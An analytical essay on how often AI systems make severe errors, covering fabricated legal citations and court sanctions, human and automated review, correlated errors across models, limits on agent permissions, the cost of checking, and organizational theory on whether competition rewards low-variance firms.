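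To compare general chatbots over time, Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT, each of which was once the default for free users. They checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fake or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% with a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

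Even a low rate per citation can leave many briefs with at least one error. The table assumes that errors are independent.

| Share of citations that are invented | Chance of at least one in a brief with 10 citations | With 30 citations |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (GPT-3.5) | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o version) | 12% | 31% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 49% | 87% |

In practice, errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would leave more briefs without any. But newer models put more citations in each document and use less famous cases, which are harder to check. Liu and colleagues also counted only the most obvious errors, which excluded real cases cited for points they do not support.

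The rise with GPT-5.1 may not contradict Charlotin's explanation. The study's requests resembled filings in which courts had found fake citations, so the rates may be higher than for ordinary legal work. The study also covered only free versions of ChatGPT and ended in late 2025, before the quarters in which the number of court decisions appeared to fall. It still shows that a newer model can be worse at citations than an older one, even if it is better at most other things.

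### What penalties did courts impose?

Most decisions in the database do not record a fine. The table uses Vaquill's count of American decisions involving lawyers.

| Recorded outcome | Decisions | Share of 587 |
|---|---|---|
| Any sum above $1 | 158 | 27% |
| A sum of $5,000 or more | 69 | 12% |
| A professional sanction | 116 | 20% |

The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These sums combine fines with orders to pay the other side's legal costs. Some decisions appear in more than one row.

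Two batches of 50 consecutive entries, from November 2025 and January 2026, show the usual outcomes. The entries cover many countries and include people representing themselves. Of the 100, 31 list a warning and many others list no penalty. Only seven list a meaningful sum in US dollars. Those sums total $38,850, and a single order for $28,000 makes up 72% of it.

A single case makes up much less of the total over a longer period. Vaquill's figures imply that the 158 sums add up to at least $480,000, because 69 of them are $5,000 or more and half are at least $3,000. The Oregon case is therefore at most 23% of that total.

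The largest sums are still far above the typical one. If penalties followed an exponential distribution with a median of $3,000, the chance of one as large as the Oregon sum would be about one in 110 billion. That rules out this distribution but does not show that penalties have a heavy tail. Estimating the shape of the tail would require the individual sums, with fines and legal costs separated.

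Legal costs account for some of the largest sums. Under the rule used in *Mata*, American courts can fine only as much as is needed to deter a repeat, while an award of costs depends on how much work the other side did. The $28,000 case combined a $3,000 fine with $25,000 in costs. UIC Law Library reports that a Florida case led to an award of more than $85,000 in legal fees and a disciplinary referral. A Canadian tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the country's highest such award, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

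The more serious penalties restrict a lawyer's right to work. In 2023, a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, with all but 90 days on hold during probation. The lawyer had noticed the fake cases before a hearing, failed to tell the court and falsely blamed an intern. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. Vaquill quotes the court as writing that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the lawyers had disclosed their AI use and apologized. The penalty for the same error can therefore vary greatly with what the lawyer does next.

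False citations can also harm clients and opponents. A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In New Mexico, a lawyer appealing a murder conviction filed police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, as The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports. A damaged appeal could hurt the convicted client far more than the fine hurts the lawyer. The penalties in the database therefore understate the harm these errors can do.

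### Did the penalties change behavior?

The database does not record what happens to lawyers' businesses after a ruling, so evidence on lost clients and closures is anecdotal. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one case, all from solo or small firms. One of them appeared in four cases within 30 days and was reportedly closing his practice and giving up his license. His reported closure is the clearest sign of a business failure, but it followed repeated errors, and he may have had other reasons to close.

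A single fine of a few thousand dollars is unlikely to close a firm with steady income. A suspension could be much worse for a lawyer who works alone than for a larger firm, which can give the work to someone else. Courts also sometimes hold the individual responsible and spare the firm. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who had to pay $2,500 personally after filing invented quotations and then correcting the filing only by removing the quotation marks. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. The firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, received no penalty.

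Small fines may not deter lawyers from filing unchecked briefs. If checking a brief takes an hour worth $300, a $3,000 fine makes the check worthwhile only if the chance of having to pay is above 10%. A suspension that costs $100,000 in lost income would make it worthwhile at any chance above 0.3%. Lawyers also have a duty to check their citations and a reputation to protect, but a lawyer who has filed several unchecked briefs without trouble may underestimate the risk.

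Some lawyers know that AI invents citations but trust it anyway. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven fake or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered them to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of the brief's request.

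Others may not realize how much they rely on AI. In November 2026, a senior British prosecutor was criticized for citing a nonexistent case. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the reference came from an AI answer in an internet search.

Penalties for lawyers have even less influence on people who represent themselves. The AI-written complaints in Cohen-Sasson's study came disproportionately from people who had not appeared earlier in the data. Many of them have probably never heard of *Mata*, and they will not be in court often enough to learn from a first mistake. Most also have no subscription to the databases lawyers use to check citations. Automatic citation checking may help them more than publicizing more fines.

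The continued filings do not prove that penalties failed, because publicity may have made each lawyer more careful while the number of lawyers using AI grew faster. Judges have still become less patient. Liu and colleagues quote a federal court that raised its penalty because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct." In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules to require filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist.

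## How far can checking and limits on AI reduce severe errors?

A firm checks its work before customers see it, so the errors that reach them depend on both what the model gets wrong and what the checks miss. The firm can also limit what AI can damage, which helps even when nobody notices an error.

### How often do people catch AI errors?

Reviewers often accept wrong answers from a system they have come to trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers simulated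 the AI, so the study measures how radiologists respond to advice, not how a real product performs.

A visible failure can make people more careful. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent that sometimes produced silent defects, meaning faulty code that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 that came after a single correct task. These numbers are small. Participants were often highly confident when they missed defects.

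Errors may also become harder to catch as models improve, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items. Severe errors in AI work are usually much rarer than that. Combining more annotators' judgments did not help at the 10% rate, because a majority vote fails when most voters miss the target.

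The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work.

Reviewers do better when they know the subject and the task resembles their job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people relied too much on automated advice and four in which they didn't. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The mammogram study shows that expertise doesn't guarantee good checking, but first-hand knowledge of the case may help. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the false description, and the least experienced left it in.

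### Fewer errors, but a larger severe share

Review can remove most errors and still leave most of the severe ones. Suppose AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 tasks, and 10 of them are severe. If reviewers catch 80% of the minor errors and 30% of the severe ones, they remove 75 of the 100 errors but miss 7 of the 10 severe ones.

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 90 | 18 |
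| Severe errors | 10 | 7 |
| All errors | 100 | 25 |
| Severe share | 10% | 28% |

Total errors fall by three quarters, but severe errors fall by only 30%. If nearly all the cost comes from severe errors, the firm's losses also fall by about 30%. A manager who tracks only the number of errors would greatly overestimate the benefit.

In general, if a share *s* of errors is severe and reviewers catch a share *c* of severe errors and *m* of minor ones, the severe share after review is

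s(1 − c) / [s(1 − c) + (1 − s)(1 − m)]

This is higher than *s* whenever reviewers catch severe errors less often than minor ones. Whether they do depends on the work and the reviewer.

Medical dictation offers a real-world test of checking. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) followed 217 notes from the software's first draft to the version the doctor signed. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly affect a patient's care.

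| Stage | All errors | Clinically significant | Significant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 8,161 | 468 | 5.7% |
| After professional transcriptionists | 461 | 41 | 8.9% |
| After the doctor signed | 328 | 21 | 6.4% |

Transcriptionists removed 94.5% of the minor errors and 91.2% of the significant ones, so significant errors made up a larger share of those left, as in the example, though the increase was much smaller. Doctors then removed 27% of the remaining minor errors and 49% of the remaining significant ones, perhaps because they were more likely to correct a wrong dose than a missing "the". Over both stages, minor and significant errors fell by almost the same proportion.

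Reviewers can also be fairly good at spotting large errors in a subject they know. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed AI ratings of teaching videos, on a five-point scale, to 12 people with teaching experience, after secretly changing some ratings by at least two points. The reviewers recorded how much they agreed with each rating. For a random pair of one planted error and one correct rating, their answers would rank the error lower about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reviewers knew the AI could be wrong, and the researchers kept only errors that someone could confirm from the video.

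These results suggest that the 80% and 30% in the example are too pessimistic for errors that look wrong to an expert. They are more realistic for errors that look normal, such as a plausible number in the wrong currency. The harm from such an error depends on what someone does with the number, and there may be no sign of it on the page.

### Automatic checks

A program can check work reliably when it can compare the work with something definite. It can look up whether a cited case exists, add up a column again or run a piece of code on inputs with known results. It is also unaffected by fatigue or growing trust in the model, which can make human reviewers less careful. In five runs of *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system of AI agents that write scientific papers, automatic checks stopped 85 errors, and the agent responsible fixed each one. The errors ranged from citation labels that pointed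 to nothing to tables too wide for the page. However, the checks were sometimes wrong.

Work that passes a check can still contain errors the check doesn't test for. The code with silent defects in the coding experiment passed its checks, and a real case cited for the wrong point would pass a citation check.

Some checks can detect errors without knowing the right answer. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a program can detect the contradiction without doing the arithmetic. In the models' written answers, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared. The check missed the rest because both models consistently accepted the false claim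 and rejected the true one.

Firms often use another language model as a judge when no program can look up the answer. These judges are much better at spotting wrong statements than missing ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, planted a single error in each of a set of medical notes and compared the judges' scores for the flawed note and a clean copy. Judges scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact, compared with 50% for guessing.

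The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the conversation between doctor and patient and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean notes. It still missed most omissions, including many that could affect treatment.

People also have trouble noticing missing information. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a lawyer can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. This may be too pessimistic about reviewers who know the case, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

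An automated reviewer can also find errors that people overlook. *One note in three* (2026) cites a comparison in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The comparison comes from a vendor, and some of the additional errors may be false alarms.

### Repetition and second models

Asking for a second answer works well when errors are independent. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% will get past both. But if the first model also accepts every false claim that the second accepts, 5% will get past both, and using the two together gives no more protection than using the second alone.

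Gorbett and colleagues give the formula for cases in between:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. With error rates of 10% and 5% and a correlation of 0.26, both models are wrong 2.2% of the time, more than four times the rate for independent errors.

Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activity and found that the correlation was 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family. Using different families made little difference to the share of false claims that both models accepted, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the judgments but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A more accurate checker may therefore help more than one from a different company.

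The broadest evidence on shared errors comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which used two public collections of multiple-choice answers to measure how often two models picked the same wrong option when both were wrong. Among 71 models in one collection, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models in the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

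Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. With *k* judges and an average correlation *φ* between their errors, the number of independent votes is roughly

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Unanimous agreement among judges can mislead. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member at 71.8%. The questions concerned subtle differences in meaning on which people also disagree, so the error rates would be lower in most office work.

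The same thing happens with legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often chose a tempting wrong answer.

Combining models cannot correct errors that they all make. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A method that picks one of their answers could therefore be right on at most 94.8% of the problems. A statistical estimate based on correlations between pairs of models put the share that all would fail at only 2.3%, so a firm that tests its models two at a time could underestimate how often they all fail.

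Several models are more useful for finding errors than for voting on answers. A person can investigate a problem that only one model flags, whereas a majority vote would discard it. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which could make investigating every warning time-consuming.

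### Limits on what AI can do

Limits on what AI may do reduce the value exposed to its errors, so they work even when nobody spots an error. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed losses, the chance of a contract being worth more than *r* dollars was (1,000/*r*)², and an error destroyed at most half of the contract's value. Suppose the firm now gives every contract worth more than $10,000 to a person. These are only 1% of the contracts, but they hold 10% of the total value. The largest possible loss from a single AI error, which had no upper limit before, is now $5,000.

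People can also make mistakes on the large contracts, and small losses can add up. If the agent makes the same mistake on 200 contracts worth $10,000 each, the firm can still lose $1 million. So the firm also needs a limit on the total value the agent can handle before someone reviews its work.

Firms can also limit the damage by making an agent's actions reversible. An agent can schedule a payment for the next day, or move records to a holding area that a separate process empties after a month instead of deleting them itself. Backups make lost data recoverable, but only if the agent cannot change them. If its permissions cover both a database and its backup, one wrong command can destroy both. With a separate backup that runs every night, the firm loses at most a day's data and the time it takes to restore the rest.

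Some of an agent's errors have effects outside the firm that remain after the firm has restored its own systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats these external effects as a separate danger in long tasks. Restoring a backup cannot recall an email or undo a decision that a client made using a wrong report. Actions that can have such effects need approval in advance, which makes the agent slower and less useful.

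Many firms already limit how long agents work on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. However, the argument for stricter permissions and separate backups rests more on reasoning like the contract example than on experiments that measure how much these measures reduce losses.

A system can also hand work to a person when its confidence is low, which helps only if its confidence separates good work from bad. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. Recent models are better calibrated, which should make handovers more useful.

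### Training models to fail predictably

A firm could set better limits if it knew how bad the worst failures were likely to be. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, described earlier, extends a line through the highest risk scores in a small test. Its forecasts can be badly wrong if real use includes a rare kind of request that the test lacked. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* on real user requests marked as toxic. Their risk score was the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models.

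Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of training tasks at random into a small group, which represents the test, and a large group, which represents real use. They forecast the large group's highest scores from the small group and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. A model could become more predictable by getting worse, so they apply an adjustment for a task only if it would lower that task's risk. They also train the model to preserve its ordinary behavior.

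They tested this mainly on two artificial problems. In one, a language model had to keep a password secret. The new training method cut the average squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which makes a typical error about eight times smaller. Training aimed only at lowering the risk cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In the other problem, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding rare traps. There the new method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as training the agent simply to perform better. In both problems, the new method reduced the worst-case risk at least about as much as training aimed directly at reducing it.

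The method improved forecasts less on the toxic requests, where the median improvement in squared error was a factor of 3.3 for one small model. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading systems have. A firm would also need access to the model's training and a score for how close each task came to failure, which is hard to define for legal advice or financial analysis. The training must also include the rare kinds of task that matter, so the method offers little protection against a failure nobody has imagined.

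### When does checking cost more than AI saves?

Checking can use up most of the savings from AI. In the GDPval test of professional tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues found that using GPT-5 instead of an expert cut costs by a factor of 474 if nobody checked the work, but by a factor of only 1.18 with the expert review and rework described earlier. With the older GPT-4o, the process including review and rework cost more than having the expert do everything.

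Their formula explains the difference. Write *H* for the cost of doing the task by hand, *R* for the cost of reviewing the AI's attempt, *M* for the cost of running the model and *w* for the chance that its work is good enough. The average cost with AI is

M + R + (1 − w)H

On average, *H* was $361, *R* was $86 and *M* was less than a dollar, so AI saves money only if *w* is above about 86/361, or 24%. GPT-5's *w* was 39% and GPT-4o's was 12.5%. If a more thorough review had cost over $140, GPT-5 would not have saved money either.

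Better models raise *w*, but they don't remove the cost of review. Even a perfect model would still cost about a quarter as much as the expert if someone spent $86 checking each task. The comparison somewhat understates AI's savings, because firms often review human work too and Patwardhan and colleagues left out that cost.

How long should a reviewer look? Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, assumes that finding an error that is there takes *κ* minutes on average, and that the chance of having missed it shrinks exponentially with time. If a share *q* of drafts contain an error, a missed error costs *c* minutes of work and fixing one costs *r* minutes, the best checking time is

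V = κ ln[q(c − r)/κ]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table uses Lijo's example values of 5 minutes to find an error and 10 to fix it, with errors in 1% of drafts.

| Cost of a missed error | Best checking time | Drafts that still contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 100 hours | 12 minutes | 0.08% |
| 1,000 hours | 24 minutes | 0.008% |

For a task that takes 90 minutes by hand, 24 minutes of checking leaves a large saving. For one that takes 20 minutes, checking takes longer than doing the work, so AI has no advantage unless people doing the task themselves would make such severe errors more often. AI therefore loses its advantage first on short tasks with high exposure.

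In this model, better AI makes the work faster but not more reliable until it is so accurate that checking is no longer worth the time. If the error rate in the first row rose from 1% to 10%, the reviewer would spend 12 minutes on each draft, and 0.85% of drafts would still contain an error. The model assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error. This is optimistic for severe errors, because an omission or a plausible wrong number may stay hidden no matter how long the review takes.

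Drafts also take up time when nobody needs them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies AI drafted for them. The system drafted a reply to every patient message, although 80% of the messages never received one. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that adapting drafts to each doctor's writing style reduced editing by 26%.

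A firm can save time by checking less. Lijo tested how this affects errors, using an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each brief against company filings. When told that errors were one-tenth as common in the drafts as they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. A firm that trusts AI too much can therefore look more efficient than a careful rival until a missed error proves expensive.

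## Does selection among organizations reward low variance?

In 1984, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that selection favors organizations that perform reliably, meaning that they deliver products and services at the promised time and quality (Kelly and Amburgey, *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, 1991). They believed that organizations are set apart by their ability to act collectively "with relatively small variance in quality" (quoted in Rockart and Mitchell, *High Point or Hobgoblin?*, 2006).

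Hannan and Freeman's main reason is that members, investors and customers may value reliability more than efficiency. To perform reliably, an organization has to repeat the same routines, which makes it stable but hard to change. Changing its core features disrupts those routines for a while and raises the risk of failure. Hannan and Freeman list these features as goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. By their reasoning, a firm that moves its main work from people to AI is more likely to fail during the changeover, even if the AI does the work better.

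According to Singh and Lumsden's *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (1990), the claim concerns modern societies and depends on people being willing to give up some efficiency for reliability. Hannan and Freeman were also comparing formal organizations with looser groups of people. The fact that organizations are steadier than informal groups doesn't prove that the steadier of two firms will win.

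Kelly and Amburgey illustrate the demand for reliability with Eastern Airlines' shuttle service, which guaranteed every passenger a seat. Eastern had to keep spare aircraft ready, and on June 12, 1961, it used one to carry a single passenger who did not fit on the scheduled flight. The publicity more than made up for the loss on that flight. A second such flight would probably have attracted much less attention, so the example shows that reliability can help sell a service, but not that providing it is always profitable.

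### A minimum standard or a prize

Low variance and reliability are not quite the same. A promise sets a minimum, whereas variance also counts results that are better than promised. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a firm's result in each period follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of *σ*, and the firm fails if the result is below 80. The chance of failure is

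P(result < 80) = Φ((80 − 100) / σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a normally distributed result is less than *z* standard deviations above the mean. Suppose also that a result above 110 wins a prize, such as a major contract. The table compares two firms with the same mean, assuming that periods are independent.

| | Standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing in one period | 2.3% | 15.9% |
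| Chance of winning in one period | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Chance of surviving ten periods | 79% | 18% |
| Chance of winning before failing | 87% | 66% |

Doubling the standard deviation makes failure seven times as likely and winning about twice as likely, so whether variance helps depends on the threshold. The steadier firm does better if customers only require 80, while the more variable firm does better if they reward only results above 110 and forgive everything else. If a firm has to survive until its first win, the steadier one is more likely to succeed, although it usually takes longer.

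A higher average can make up for higher variance, but the increase has to be large. With a standard deviation of 20, the mean would have to rise from 100 to 120 to bring the chance of failure back to 2.3%. For a weak firm, higher variance can improve the odds of survival. If the minimum were 110 and the mean still 100, doubling the standard deviation would cut the chance of failure from 84% to 69%.

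A firm's overall results can be steady even if results on individual tasks vary. When errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average over *n* tasks is the single-task standard deviation divided by √*n*. A large firm can therefore tolerate a lot of run-to-run inconsistency, but not failures that recur on every task of the same type, like those of system B in the earlier comparison. If a client brings 100 tasks of one type and leaves when more than 20 fail, the chance of losing the client is one in ten with system B and less than one in 1,000 with system A.

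The normal distribution also makes large gains and large losses equally likely, which may not be true of real work. Suppose one firm scores 95 in 19 periods out of 20 and 195 in the other, while a second firm scores 105 in 19 periods out of 20 and 5 in the other. Both have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 22. The first firm wins the prize 5% of the time and never falls below 80, while the second never wins and fails 5% of the time. The second resembles a firm whose AI usually does slightly better work than people but occasionally makes a severe error.

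*Experiential Learning, Competitive Selection, and Downside Risk* supports this distinction with simulations. Competition among agents strongly favored options with low downside risk, roughly the risk of bad results. These options became common even when their total risk was significantly higher than that of comparable options with more downside risk. Hannan and Freeman's claim is therefore easier to defend as a claim about bad results than about variance in general.

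### Compounding

Variance can also shrink a firm that never falls below a fixed minimum. If a firm with $100 gains 50% in one period and loses 40% in the next, it has $150 and then $90. The average change is +5%, but the firm shrinks by about 5% a period, and after 20 periods it has only $35. For moderate swings, the long-run growth rate is roughly

g ≈ μ − σ²/2

where *μ* is the average change and *σ* its standard deviation. Here that gives 0.05 − 0.45²/2 ≈ −0.05.

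If gains and losses instead come at random with equal chances, a large group of such firms will on average grow to 2.65 times its original total size after 20 periods. But only about a quarter of the firms will have grown, and a few lucky ones will account for most of the total. An investor with small stakes in many of the firms could profit from a practice that shrinks most of them.

Compounding reduces growth much less when swings are small. A standard deviation of 10% lowers growth by only about half a percentage point per period. A firm can also limit how much of its capital is at risk. If the same gains and losses apply to only a fifth of that capital, the firm alternates between +10% and −8% and grows by about 0.6% per period.

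### Competition for first place

Some markets reward only the best result, as when several firms compete for one contract or race to make the same discovery. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, modeled a firm competing with *N* rivals whose results are independent and follow the same normal distribution. If the firm's results also follow that distribution, its chance of coming first is 1/(*N* + 1). March used simulations to find which combinations of mean and variance would give the firm a better chance.

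With one rival, only a higher mean gives the firm an advantage. As the number of rivals grows, variance matters more, and in the limit the mean becomes irrelevant. The table applies March's model to a firm whose rivals all have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

| The firm's mean and standard deviation | First against 1 rival | Against 10 | Against 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 10 (same as rivals) | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
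| 100 and 20 | 50% | 23% | 11% |
| 95 and 20 | 41% | 16% | 7% |
| 105 and 5 | 67% | 8.4% | 0.06% |

The firm in the last row does better work on average and is twice as steady as its rivals. It beats any single rival two times out of three, but against 100 of them it almost never comes first, because one of them nearly always has an exceptional result. The firm in the third row does worse work on average but is seven times as likely to come first as an ordinary rival.

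Higher variance also makes a firm more likely to come last. In a field of 101, the firm with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 has an 11% chance of the worst result and an 11% chance of the best. March concluded that greater reliability brings "a smaller chance of primacy among competitors."

March applied this to the computers of the time. He expected more data and more detailed analysis to improve the reliability of decisions faster than their average quality. That would help a firm avoid last place but could lower its chance of coming first. He also noted that a new technology can raise both the average and the variance while people have little experience with it. AI could have either effect. In the consultant experiment, it raised the average quality of the shoe work with little change in relative spread.

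The model can also explain why firms with low average performance might take large risks, since more variance can help them when finishing near the top matters a great deal. March argued that this forces stronger rivals to accept more variance too, until average performance hardly matters.

These results assume that each firm's performance is independent of the others'. If firms share an error because they use the same AI model, their ranking may not change, but they could all fall below a minimum standard at once.

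### What firms learn from their own experience and from others

Firms also drop practices that have gone badly, often after only a few tries. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the resulting bias the hot stove effect. A firm that overestimates a practice eventually discovers the mistake through continued use, but one that underestimates it stops using it and never finds out. Both learning and competitive selection are therefore biased against risky and unfamiliar options, including good ones.

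Suppose a new tool is better than the old method by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20. A firm that tries the tool once and keeps it only if it beats the old method has a 40% chance of rejecting it. If the standard deviation were only 5, the chance would be 16%. Averaging four trials of the more variable tool would lower the chance from 40% to 31%. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces this bias against variable options, but also makes people more likely to stay with an option that really is poor.

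*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias appears even when people only use an option less after a bad experience, rather than giving it up completely. Even among learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability, most end up underestimating the option's value. The paper also cites support from laboratory experiments and from field data on executives' risk taking.

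When severe errors are rare, early experience can mislead in the opposite direction, making managers more comfortable with a practice that competition eventually selects against. The firm that scores 105 in 19 periods out of 20 has a 60% chance of going ten periods without a disaster. Until one happens, its managers see only above-average results and have no reason to stop. In the simulations of downside risk, agents who learned from experience came to prefer that risk slightly, while competition strongly favored those who avoided it.

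Copying other firms doesn't solve this problem, because firms ruined by a practice are no longer there to observe. Denrell examined this bias in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). A risky practice that has no effect on average performance can appear to improve it when only the survivors are observed. Books and business journalism add to the bias by focusing on successful firms.

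In the threshold model, the firms that survive one period have an average result of 100.6 if their standard deviation is 10, and 105.8 if it is 20. The second average is higher because more of the firms with poor results have failed and dropped out of it. A manager who compared only survivors would conclude that the riskier practice adds about five points, when it adds nothing and makes failure seven times as likely. Success stories about firms that rely heavily on AI call for the same caution.

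### Do variable firms close more often?

The most direct test is *The Liability of Volatility and How it Changes Over Time* (Lundmark, Coad and colleagues, 2019), which used Barclays bank accounts to track 6,578 new firms in England and Wales for ten years from 2004 or until they closed. It measured volatility as the standard deviation of monthly revenue divided by its mean, so a large firm does not count as volatile merely because it handles more money.

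Volatility in one year strongly predicted closure in the next, even after the researchers accounted for size, growth, industry, region, the founders' backgrounds and overdraft use. Their estimates imply that a 0.6 increase in volatility, about one standard deviation in the firms' first year, raises the odds of closing by almost half. The link was stronger among firms with sales in every month, so seasonal businesses with months without sales do not explain it.

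Volatile firms also spent more time over their overdraft limits, a sign that they had used up their reserves. But volatility was linked much less strongly to financial default than to closure. An increase of 0.6 in volatility raised the odds of default by only about 10%. Many owners probably closed before they ran out of money, because unpredictable income made the business less attractive than a job or another investment.

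Lundmark and colleagues also separated selection from learning. Average volatility fell from 0.84 in the first year to 0.70 among the firms that remained in the tenth. About 79% of the fall came from volatile firms closing. The rest came from changes within the surviving firms and was too small to distinguish from chance. This is what one would expect from Hannan and Freeman's emphasis on selection.

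However, revenue is a poor measure of the quality of a firm's work. Monthly sales can swing because of one large order or a customer who pays late. Erratic sales may also be partly a symptom of a business that is already failing. And a firm whose AI makes one disastrous error every ten years could have steady revenue until the error happens, so the study would classify it as low-risk.

Choi (2018), in *Entrepreneurial Risk Taking*, used US Census Bureau records to study founders who could earn more as employees elsewhere. Choi's model predicts that such founders take larger risks because they have a better job to return to. In the data, their firms closed more often, growth varied more from firm to firm, and the survivors grew faster. This fits the threshold model, in which variance makes both failure and exceptional success more likely. But founders with good alternatives may also close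 a mediocre business sooner, so some of the extra closures may be unrelated to large losses.

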